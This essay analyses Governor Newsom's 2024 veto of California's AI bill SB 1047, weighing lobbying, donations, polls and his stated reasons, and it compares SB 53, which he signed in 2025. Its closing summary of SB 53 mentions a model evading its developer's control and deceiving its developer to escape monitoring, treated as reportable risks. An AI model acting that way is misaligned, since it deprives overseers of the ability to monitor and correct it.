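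Y Combinator, a start-up incubator that OpenAI's Sam Altman once ran, organised a letter in which more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traced the claim to a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Wiener called the claim false, but legislators removed the provision in August. Both a16z and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, but they also owned stakes in OpenAI.

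The large companies mostly made an economic argument. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models such as its own Llama, and later hosted events in San Francisco to rally start-ups against it. In August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter quoted by MPR News (2024) that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener replied that moving would not help because the bill applied to any company offering services to Californians.

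Some opponents had less to gain commercially. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) that the bill would probably have shut out universities and nonprofits that build on open-source models. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that no amendment could have fixed the bill, and that the state should instead restrict certain applications and punish "bad actors."

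On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. Zoe Lofgren organised the letter, and Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa also signed it. They wrote that the bill would create risks for California's economy "with very little public safety benefit". The next day Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

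White and Korte's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (Politico, 2024) gives the fullest account of this pressure. Lofgren also wrote to the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas, and personally urged other lawmakers to reject the bill before a key vote. Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, may have had a reason unrelated to AI. Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress, her daughter was a likely rival for the seat, and many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to weaken him.

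Opponents also cited one another as authorities. *Lies and deception*, an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that Pelosi cited both Fei-Fei Li and the eight representatives, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the representatives. Newsom therefore heard from many prominent critics, but not all of them had assessed the bill independently.

### Friends, lobbyists and donors

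Newsom had ties to the tech industry long before the bill. Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is the godfather of his oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*.

Opponents of the bill hired lobbyists who already knew the governor. Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that a16z hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant Newsom had attended against California's pandemic rules. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom.

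The investor Ron Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener, and White and Korte listed him among those who fought the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said Conway had reportedly lobbied hard and seemed to threaten Wiener's career. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, also said he lobbied against it. Both publications were openly angry about the veto, and neither described a specific conversation between Conway and Newsom.

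Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom defeat the 2021 recall attempt, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Los Angeles Times counted more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to that campaign, including Conway, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. These gifts came more than two years before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so they could not have been payment for the veto.

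CalMatters explained that companies must report how much they spend on lobbying each quarter, but not how much they spend on each bill. It also found that the state does not require anyone to disclose which offices or staff members meet lobbyists. The required filings therefore cannot show how often a16z's lobbyist spoke to the governor's staff, or what they discussed.

Lobbying totals can overstate how much a company spent on SB 1047. Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying from July to September 2024, the largest quarterly sum in a decade, but $9.75 million of that went to two associations that advertised against bills requiring technology companies to pay for journalism. The remaining amount, about $1 million, covered SB 1047, more than 30 other bills and all of Google's other lobbying. Wiener said in LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*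 that Google's activity on his bill was "not a tidal wave" and took place mostly online.

Meta spent much less. Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 on all their California lobbying in the first half of 2024, of which about $520,000 was Google's, leaving roughly $280,000 for Meta. Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the following quarter.

Google also gave $107,500 in political donations to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. The legislators had already voted on SB 1047, and Newsom was not among the recipients.

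The members of Congress had received more from the industry. Lovely examined the 20 largest career contributors to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna and found $2.7 million from leading AI companies and AI investors, and $1.5 million from software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. The totals include gifts from the companies' employees, many of whom presumably live in the three members' Silicon Valley districts. Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These interests are some reason to discount the politicians' advice, but they are little evidence of how Newsom weighed it.

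### The campaign for a signature

The bill also had famous supporters. Elon Musk endorsed it on 26 August, although he ran an AI company, xAI, and had publicly insulted Wiener. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, wrote that he and Musk had discussed the bill days before the endorsement. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

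Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill, initially made its support conditional on several changes, including the removal of the proposed Frontier Model Division. After legislators made many of them in August, it wrote a letter that stopped just short of an endorsement, saying the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It also warned that its work with experts in biological and cyber defence showed a growing potential for serious misuse, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Some of the bill's supporters resented the changes, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, accused Anthropic of lobbying against the bill's passage.

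More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also supported the bill. Employees of leading AI companies told Newsom that its requirements were "feasible and appropriate", which contradicted warnings from some of their employers.

The largest celebrity effort came in the last days before the veto. More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures asked Newsom to protect everyone, "not just [...] a few Silicon Valley giants", the Los Angeles Times reported. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union also backed the bill.

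Not all of these supporters shared the bill's concern with catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten observed that SAG-AFTRA's first letter seemed mainly concerned with AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, although a later open letter addressed extreme risks more directly. On 17 September, Newsom appeared with the union's president, Fran Drescher, to announce that he had signed two bills restricting digital copies of performers. He could therefore give the union much of what it wanted from AI law without signing SB 1047.

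### What the polls measured

Most published polls found that Californians supported the bill, but its supporters or opponents ran or promoted nearly all of them. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned the earliest, in May, and found 77 per cent support. AIPI reported majority support in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) describes the one poll that found more opposition than support, which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted.

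| Poll in 2024 | Run or promoted by | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AIPI | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with questions agreed with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |

The wording of the Chamber's poll explains its result. The pollster told respondents that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The question did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or the $100 million threshold. The Chamber told Lovely that the wording came directly from the bill.

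The September poll is the most useful because Ball, who opposed the bill, helped write the questions. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* set out both sides' arguments before asking 1,018 likely voters for their opinion, and 62 per cent supported the bill. Support looked less firm when the pollsters named supporters and opponents and summarised their views, with 48 per cent siding with the supporters and 33 per cent with the critics.

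Fortune (2024) cited a national YouGov poll in which nearly 80 per cent of voters supported the bill. That figure does not show how many people would have changed their vote because of the bill. AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues.

### What Newsom said in public

Newsom was wary of strict AI rules before a16z began its public campaign in June. At an AI summit in Berkeley in May, he said over-regulating and chasing a "shiny object" could put California in a "perilous position". He also said that the state had an obligation to lead, and that it was important to respond when inventors such as Hinton called for regulation.

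Newsom spoke most fully about SB 1047 on 17 September, in a conversation with Benioff at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) noted that he may have been playing to an audience of technology workers. He said he wanted rules that supported "risk taking, but not recklessness", and feared SB 1047's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

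Newsom then asked which risks from AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. "I can't solve for everything," he said. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he called some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical". He signed several on stage, including restrictions on election deepfakes.

Newsom suggested that people had probably exaggerated how much SB 1047 would disrupt AI companies overnight, but he feared that California would lose its lead if he signed the "wrong bills" over several years. He also felt responsible for addressing some of the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said even the technology's strongest promoters shared.

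Newsom remained publicly undecided. He said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and doubted that many of the people with feelings about it had read it. He said "I'm processing that" about the risk to open source, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that Government Technology republished as *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*.

### From the conference to the message

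The table sets what reporters quoted or described from the conference beside the message Newsom sent on 29 September.

| Concern | 17 September | Veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers | His main example of a chilling effect | Absent |
| California's lead in AI | Wrong bills could erode it over several years | Counts the state's leading companies and warns of lost innovation |
| Kinds of risk | Demonstrable or hypothetical? | Stresses "demonstrable" and "known" risks, but rejects waiting for a catastrophe |
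| Breadth of the bill | Other bills were "more surgical" | The bill ignored how people used AI |
| Inaction in Washington | The federal government had failed to regulate | California might have to act alone |
| Thresholds based on size | Not reported | First objection |
| False sense of security | Not reported | Central to that objection |
| "Empirical trajectory analysis" | Not reported | Required for an acceptable law |

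Newsom raised concerns about open source at Dreamforce but left them out of his veto message. Changes to the bill cannot explain the omission, because legislators had finished amending SB 1047 in August, before he spoke. He may have found the objection harder to defend in writing, but he never explained why he dropped it.

At the conference, Newsom contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, which seemed to count against a bill about disasters that had not happened. He softened this position in the veto message, where he kept the word "demonstrable" but dropped "hypothetical", and accepted that the state should act before a disaster. He also demanded an empirical analysis, which made his concern with demonstrable risks a condition for future legislation. His earlier praise for "surgical" bills became an argument for rules based on how AI is used.

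The complaint about size is harder to trace to the Dreamforce talk. There, Newsom worried that the bill would affect too much of the industry. In the veto message, he added that it would regulate too few models. TechCrunch, Bloomberg and the Chronicle quoted only parts of a long conversation, so he may have mentioned the second concern there too. But all three were looking for clues to his decision, and none reported it.

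### Did the pressure change his decision?

The clearest link between the campaign and Newsom's words is the contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. In their letter of 15 August, the eight House Democrats complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting "demonstrable AI risks" such as deepfakes. Newsom used the same two adjectives a month later. A photograph published by Roll Call shows him sitting beside Lofgren at the Democratic National Convention a few days after she sent the letter. He had probably read the argument or heard it from someone who had. It is less clear that the argument changed his mind, because he had been warning against over-regulation since May.

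Other similarities may have arisen because opponents tried to use language Newsom already liked. The *Open Letter* asking for a veto warned of a "chilling effect", as he later did. But its signatories began by reminding Newsom of what he had said "time and time again" about California's talent and technology. The Chamber of Commerce also quoted his "shiny object" remark to criticise the bill.

In an interview at the conference, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He also described listening backstage as two leading figures in AI argued over whether he should sign. He did not name either of them or the last caller. If his remark about the last caller was more than a joke, the outcome was still open less than two weeks before the veto. White and Korte nevertheless considered the veto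 one of his least surprising decisions of the year.

Newsom did not always side with the industry. The same month, he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, although two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, opposed it. CalMatters found that corporate lobbying in California succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, which it thought was probably an underestimate.

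Observers suggested reasons the pressure might have worked this time. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, cited the state's dependence on income tax from the technology industry. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, cited the donors a presidential candidate would need. Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, said the governor rejected the idea that he had to be the industry's friend or its enemy.

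Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, described how the campaign could have worked without any favour or threat. In KQED's *California Blinks*, he said that many people in Sacramento lacked the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects. Faced with so many warnings from the industry, they might have decided that a veto was safer.

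## Were the stated reasons the real ones, and what would each answer predict?

By the end of 2024, there was good reason to doubt that Newsom's complaint about smaller models was the deciding reason for the veto. There was less reason to think that he didn't believe it, or that he had made up his other objections. Only he and his staff knew how he had weighed his objections, so outsiders could learn more from his next decisions than from the wording of his veto message.

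The veto has three main explanations. The policy reading is that Newsom vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave in his message. The pressure reading is that he wanted to satisfy the industry or help his career, and used the message to hide this. The persuasion reading is that the industry changed his beliefs, so he was sincere about the reasons he gave, even though lobbyists had supplied them. More than one reading can be partly true, since a politician can share an industry's worries and also want its donations.

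### The case for each reading

The most popular explanation among the bill's supporters was that Newsom had given in to pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several versions of this view. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. Piper thought he was "in the pocket of lobbyists" and would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. Michael Cohen, another critic of the veto, argued that Newsom could have told the bill's author at any time that the bill did not go far enough, or could have started with the largest models and extended the law later.

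Mowshowitz also tried to explain why Newsom chose such an odd reason. He argued that when powerful people act for reasons that would sound bad, they make up a new one, often by reversing an earlier concern. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, but when he vetoed the bill he complained that it didn't regulate smaller models.

Supporters of the veto did not seem to take that complaint seriously either. CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom because the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". If the state's main business lobby had believed he wanted to regulate more models, it should have been alarmed.

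The industry's donations, hired lobbyists and friendships with Newsom suggest a motive and an opportunity for industry pressure to have caused the veto, but nobody produced evidence of a quid pro quo. Mowshowitz also listed three more likely motives: worry about innovation, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. The first is a policy judgement that Newsom had included in his veto message. Someone can therefore dismiss his complaint about small models and still largely accept that he vetoed the bill for policy reasons.

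Dean Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who took at least some of Newsom's explanation as genuine. In Hyperdimensional, Ball pointed to the 17 AI bills Newsom said he had signed and to his willingness to make California the country's main AI regulator if necessary. But Ball called the veto wise because he thought the bill tried to do too much at once, an objection Newsom did not make. The bill combined liability, customer checks at data centres, audits, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and in Ball's view only liability had received much public debate. Ball's support is therefore better evidence that Newsom intended to regulate AI than that his stated reasons for the veto were sincere. Ball also suspected him of timing the announcement for a San Francisco 49ers football game, when few people would notice.

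The best evidence that Newsom vetoed the bill for policy reasons is what he promised and did. The Office of the Governor of California said he would work "swiftly" toward a solution and return to the subject with the legislature in its next session. He named three experts, and by December the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had published its first update. These steps made a later bill harder to refuse, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to kill SB 1047.

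Promises are easy to make, however, and Mowshowitz called this one "jam tomorrow". But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many people would have to work together to find the right rules for AI, and called it "welcome news" that Newsom shared this view. Mowshowitz thought Clark was being diplomatic.

The theory that Newsom was persuaded to veto the bill explains why the lobbying was so intense, why he seemed undecided until late September and why some of his language resembled that of people who had written to him. Mowshowitz allowed that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill harmful, perhaps because its opponents had misled him.

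Some evidence suggests that they exaggerated. On 17 September, the day Newsom spoke about the chilling effect, the odds of his signing the bill fell from 46 to 20 per cent on the prediction market Polymarket. If investors had thought the bill a serious threat, technology shares should have risen. Mowshowitz found no substantial movement that day or on the first trading day after the veto. This is a crude test, since a law could burden small developers without affecting Nvidia's share price. Even if the warnings were exaggerated, Newsom may have sincerely believed them.

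### Would he have signed a broader bill?

Piper and Mowshowitz both argued that Newsom's objection that the bill covered too few models was not his real reason for vetoing it. If it had been, he should have preferred a bill that covered more, but they believed he would have liked that bill less.

They were probably right about how he would have reacted, given his worry about the bill's effect on the industry. But their inference fails because people often have more than one reason for a decision. Someone who rejects a flat as too small and too expensive would also reject a larger one at a higher rent, but size was still one of their reasons.

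A lower compute threshold would have answered only one of Newsom's three objections, that the bill left out small models. The bill would still have ignored how people used a model and lacked the evidence he wanted, and it would have put more of the industry under the same duties. If he would have vetoed that version too, his complaint about small models was not decisive, though he could still have believed it and given it some weight.

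Testing objections one at a time can give a misleading answer about all of them. Suppose each of Newsom's three objections was enough on its own to make him veto the bill. If legislators had corrected only the thresholds, he would still have vetoed it because it ignored how models were used. No single correction would have changed the result, although every objection was real. A fair test would be a bill that met all three objections by covering small models in dangerous uses, exempting the harmless functions of large ones and relying on evidence about what AI systems can do. Nobody could know in 2024 whether he would sign such a bill.

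The critics still have a good point about emphasis. Newsom put the complaint about small models first, so readers would take it for one of his main reasons. If it made little difference to his decision, he misled them about its importance, even though he may have believed everything he wrote. He also said nothing about open source, which had been his main public worry, and that makes it more likely that he misled them.

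Cohen's other point, that Newsom never asked for a wider bill, is stronger because it concerns what Newsom did. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener made a similar complaint. A governor who wants a bill he can sign has good reason to raise problems early, so his silence suggests that he was not looking for an acceptable version of SB 1047. It does not show that he thought the thresholds were sound, since he may have made up his mind only after the amendments were over, or rejected the whole approach and had no amendment to offer.

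### How a true reason can be a pretext

A stated reason can be true and still be a pretext. Suppose an employer wants to dismiss a worker for joining a union, discovers that the worker has been late five times, and gives lateness as the reason. The employer may sincerely disapprove of lateness, but the reason is still a pretext if the employer would have ignored lateness in anyone else. The way to find out is to look at how the employer treated other workers who were just as late.

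The merits of Newsom's objections can't show whether they were his real reasons. Events have partly supported his doubts about compute thresholds, but he may still have vetoed the bill for another reason, even a poor one. It is more useful to look at what he did with other bills that had the same fault.

Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how AI systems are used looks weaker as a reason for the veto because he signed AB 2013 and SB 942, which have the same fault, that month. He may have minded it more in SB 1047 because that bill imposed heavier duties.

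### What lobbyists usually achieve

Political scientists disagree about what companies get for the money they spend on lobbying. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) described two established theories: politicians trade decisions for contributions, or lobbyists supply information that changes politicians' minds. Hall and Deardorff judged the evidence for vote buying "at best mixed". They cited a careful study of two American farm bills, which implied that agricultural groups bought votes by giving only $180 more during one debate and $130 more during the other. They remarked that legislators were practically giving their votes away at those prices.

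Lobbyists also spend most of their time with allies, who shouldn't need to be paid or persuaded. Hall and Deardorff therefore proposed that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. Lobbyists give sympathetic legislators research, political intelligence and labour to help them do more of what they already want.

On that theory, Newsom was an ally of the bill's opponents, and they supplied him with arguments. He had warned against over-regulation in May, before Andreessen Horowitz began its public campaign, and whoever drafted his veto message seems to have read Zoe Lofgren's letter. But the theory fits passing a law better than it fits a veto. It assumes that influence takes substantial effort, and Hall and Deardorff made an exception for voting, which takes very little, as does a veto. Their evidence is also a poor guide to this case because the contributions were small. The typical contribution from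 an interest group's political fund was well under $1,000, while several technology executives had each given Newsom's 2021 campaign against the recall more than $100,000.

Experiments suggest that information can change politicians' positions, depending on who provides it. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) had three lobbyists send or present information about pending measures to randomly chosen members of two state legislatures. Across four experiments, they found no evidence that this made members more likely to support the measures publicly.

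In one experiment, on bills to help veterans, a member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefings to other randomly chosen legislators. Legislators co-sponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills the staff member had been assigned to explain to them, compared with 16.3 per cent when nobody briefed them and 13.5 per cent when a lobbyist did. The staff member's effect shrank to about 4 percentage points after Camp and colleagues adjusted for differences between the bills.

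If governors react the same way, Newsom was more likely to believe warnings from Lofgren, Nancy Pelosi or Fei-Fei Li than from a hired lobbyist. But the experiments cannot show that the campaign against SB 1047 failed, because they involved briefings and emails about veterans' benefits and college funding, not months of warnings from the state's richest industry.

*Testing theories of lobbying*, a draft paper by Foster (2021), considers when a politician should believe a company. A company with a stake in only one industry will praise any policy that helps that industry, so its praise is uninformative, but a company with interests on both sides of a policy is more credible. Foster found that companies with stakes in politically related industries lobbied more, and concluded that lobbying works at least partly by providing information.

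By that logic, Newsom should have discounted the warnings of investors who expected only costs from the bill, and given more weight to Anthropic, which leaned towards the bill although it would have had to comply. But Foster warned that even when lobbying is informative, rich interests can bias policy by choosing which questions to research. Opponents of SB 1047 had much more reason to study the cost of complying with it than the damage an AI-assisted attack could do.

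*Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimated that lobbying has modest effects on votes in Congress and often pushes members in the direction their constituents favour. The lobbying against SB 1047 does not fit that pattern, because most published polls found that Californians supported the bill.

### What a veto message is for

Political scientists often model vetoes as moves in a negotiation. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews this approach. An executive may reject one bill in the hope of getting a better one, and can use the veto message to tell legislators what to change. In other models, the public may blame the executive for blocking a popular bill, so the message is also a defence against that blame.

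Because SB 1047 was popular, Newsom had reason to present the veto as a demand for better protection, whatever his motive. His emphasis on small models is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than the critics supposed, and his professed concern for safety is only weak evidence of sincerity. If he wanted to negotiate, he did it badly, because he did not name a threshold, audit rule or penalty he would accept.

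Some of Newsom's language was routine. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records that he vetoed a bill for a new grant programme that September because it was important to "remain disciplined" about spending outside the budget. He ended that message with a sentence he also used for SB 1047: "For these reasons, I cannot sign this bill." He could have raised a similar budget objection to SB 1047, which would have created a new state board. Instead he gave reasons specific to AI and promised further action, which made the veto harder to defend if he later did nothing.

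### Another veto that asked for more data

On 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom rejected another of Wiener's bills partly because he wanted more data. SB 966 would have licensed pharmacy benefit managers, companies that negotiate drug prices between manufacturers, insurers and pharmacies. It would also have made them disclose what they paid manufacturers and pass on all the discounts they negotiated. CalMatters reported that three companies controlled more than 80 per cent of the market.

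The two messages have much the same structure. In *SB 966 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) commended Wiener, agreed that the companies "must be held accountable" and doubted that the bill's "expansive licensing scheme" would lower prices. He asked for "more granular information" and told a state agency to propose a way of gathering it the next year. This time he specified the evidence he wanted, including wholesale costs, fees, discounts and rebates.

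But SB 966 would have required the companies to report more data, as Newsom acknowledged at the start of his message. By vetoing it, he rejected a source of the information he wanted. He did the same the next day when he vetoed SB 1047, whose testing and incident reports would have produced evidence about frontier models.

Observers explained the SB 966 veto in the same two ways. The pharmacists' association NCPA accused Newsom of siding with "his insurance firm benefactors" in *Once again, Gavin Newsom sides with the PBMs squeezing pharmacies* (2024). In *Newsom's surprise veto of PBM regulation bill is a call for patience* (2024), the lawyer Hassan Shaikh instead interpreted the veto as a sign of restraint and reflection. A group representing about 100 large employers had lobbied against the bill and called the veto a "huge win", according to AIS Health's *Death of a PBM Reform Bill* (2024).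 Susan Bonilla, chief executive of the California Pharmacists Association, said the association had already given officials plenty of data, including figures on more than 400 pharmacy closures.

Newsom reversed himself the following year. According to KFF Health News' *Top California Democrats Clash Over How To Rein In Drug Industry Middlemen*, the Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that the three largest companies had paid their own affiliated pharmacies markups of more than 1,000 per cent on some drugs. In May, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom's budget to help lower drug costs* (2025) announced a plan to license the companies and make them report detailed prices as part of licensing.

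He therefore decided that licensing was justified without waiting for those reports. Capital & Main's *Reform Refill* noted that his plan was the same licensing as in Wiener's vetoed bill, but under a different department. When the outlet asked whether he had received the information he had said he needed, his office did not respond.

In October he signed SB 41, which went further than SB 966, the bill he had vetoed. SB 41 banned "spread pricing", in which a benefit manager charges a health plan more for a drug than it pays the pharmacy (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 41 to lower the cost of prescription drugs*, 2025). Legislators had removed that ban from SB 966 before passing it. The benefit managers' trade association supported licensing but opposed SB 41, and it accused the Newsom administration of falling for "Big Pharma's ploy" (Capitol Weekly, *SB 41*).

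Bonilla credited the reversal to new studies and growing support from both parties, which is partly a policy explanation and partly a political one. Newsom returned to the subject as promised and signed a tougher law over a powerful industry's objections, which strengthens the policy reading. But his spokeswoman told KFF Health News that drug manufacturers, another powerful industry, had backed the vetoed bill. SB 1047 had no comparably rich industry behind it. The pressure reading also has support, because the data Newsom had called for turned out not to be necessary.

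Mowshowitz mentioned speculation that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because powerful political forces did not want to give Wiener a big win. Both vetoed bills were Wiener's, but Newsom signed Wiener's SB 219 the same week he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 41 a year later, so a general wish to block Wiener does not explain the vetoes well.

The history of SB 966 and SB 41 suggests that when Newsom asks for more evidence, he may mean that he is not ready to sign, not that he will insist on the evidence before signing. He might then sign a frontier AI law without the analysis he had requested, or even with a feature he had criticised. That would show that he could set his objection aside once something else had changed, but it would not prove that the objection had been false.

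### What each reading predicts

The table gives the decisions to expect if each reading is right.

| Test | Policy reading | Pressure reading | Persuasion reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers in later frontier laws | Use or tested ability, with compute at most a first filter | Whatever the leading companies will accept, including compute | Whatever the advisers he trusts recommend |
| Use-based rules that industry opposes | Signs those aimed at high-risk uses | Vetoes them or gets them weakened | Signs them unless opponents convince him they would do harm |
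| Frontier rules that leading developers oppose | Signs them if they meet his objections | Vetoes them until developers relent or refusing costs him more | Vetoes them until people he trusts contradict the developers |
| What changes his position | Test results and incidents, even when acting is costly | Donors, elections and public anger, even without new evidence | Arguments and evidence from people he trusts |

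The trigger in a later law, whether use or compute, would be the weakest evidence of whether Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones. Many opponents of SB 1047 also wanted rules based on use, so he might sign such a law out of conviction or to please them. If he signed a law with a compute threshold, he would seem to have abandoned his first objection, but he might have concluded that nobody had a better way to decide which developers to cover.

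A frontier law that developers accept is also a poor test, since Newsom could sign it on any of the three readings. A law they oppose is a much better one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of his signing such a law is 50 per cent on the policy reading and 10 per cent on the pressure reading. If he signs, someone who had thought the two readings equally likely should favour the policy reading by five to one. A veto would shift the odds less, to nine to five in favour of the pressure reading, because a governor with sincere objections may also veto a badly designed law.

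Rules on specific uses of AI offer a separate test of Newsom's stated reasons, because the businesses that object to them are often employers and insurers rather than frontier developers. If he meant what he wrote about high-risk settings, he should be willing to sign rules for hiring or medical decisions over those objections. One veto might reflect bad drafting, but a series of them would be hard to reconcile with the view that his stated reasons were the real ones, unless he identified specific faults and later signed corrected versions.

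A serious AI incident makes it difficult to separate the effect of evidence from that of politics, because it both shows that a danger is real and makes voters angry that nobody prevented it. The most useful cases are those where evidence of danger grows while acting remains politically difficult, or where acting becomes politically easier without new evidence. Mowshowitz listed several ways Newsom might change his position, and they match the readings well. His political incentives might change, the people who influenced him might change their minds, or he might really have wanted a comprehensive law all along.

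The persuasion reading is the hardest to test because its predictions overlap with those of the other two. If Newsom's advisers are independent of the industry, he should act much as the policy reading predicts. If the industry supplies most of his information, he should act much as the pressure reading predicts. The best evidence for persuasion would be that he changed his position after independent experts contradicted the industry, while the political consequences for him stayed the same.

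### When would a government restrain AI?

If the policy reading is right, governments restrain AI when researchers can demonstrate a danger and legislators can write a rule that fits it. Better tests and thresholds should then lead to earlier laws. The main risk is that convincing evidence comes too late, perhaps from a disaster.

If Newsom vetoed the bill because of pressure from AI companies, then a government will regulate them when they consent, or when public anger would hurt its leaders politically more than the companies' hostility would. Better evidence alone will not be enough. The government may pass modest rules early, but it will pass strict ones mostly after something has gone badly wrong, which is a poor way to prevent the mass casualties SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

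If the persuasion reading is right, timing depends on who explains the technology to the people in charge. The experiment with veterans' bills suggests that governments could address this by employing their own technically trained advisers. Officials may believe their own staff on points they would discount from a lobbyist, including one for AI safety.

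## Does SB 53, the law he signed in 2025, meet his own objections?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves two of Newsom's three objections largely unanswered. The law, which he signed on 29 September 2025, has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its duties do not depend on how anyone uses a model. It does more to meet his demand for evidence, because its drafters worked from his experts' report and developers must disclose more about the risks. But it requires much less of developers than SB 1047, so he may have signed it because the industry could accept it.

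### What the law requires

The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "foundation models", general-purpose models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A start-up that downloads and adapts one does not become a frontier developer unless it uses that much compute itself.

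Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. When Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies it would regulate: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

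- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item does not cover a hacker who directs an attack with the model's help. SB 1047 would have covered that case if the model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

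A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the risks of models the developer uses only internally. The law does not define what is adequate on any of these points. Each company sets its own standard and must then follow it. This makes earlier voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise little.

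Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a frontier model when releasing it, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

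All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A catastrophe also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

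The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without facing that penalty. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

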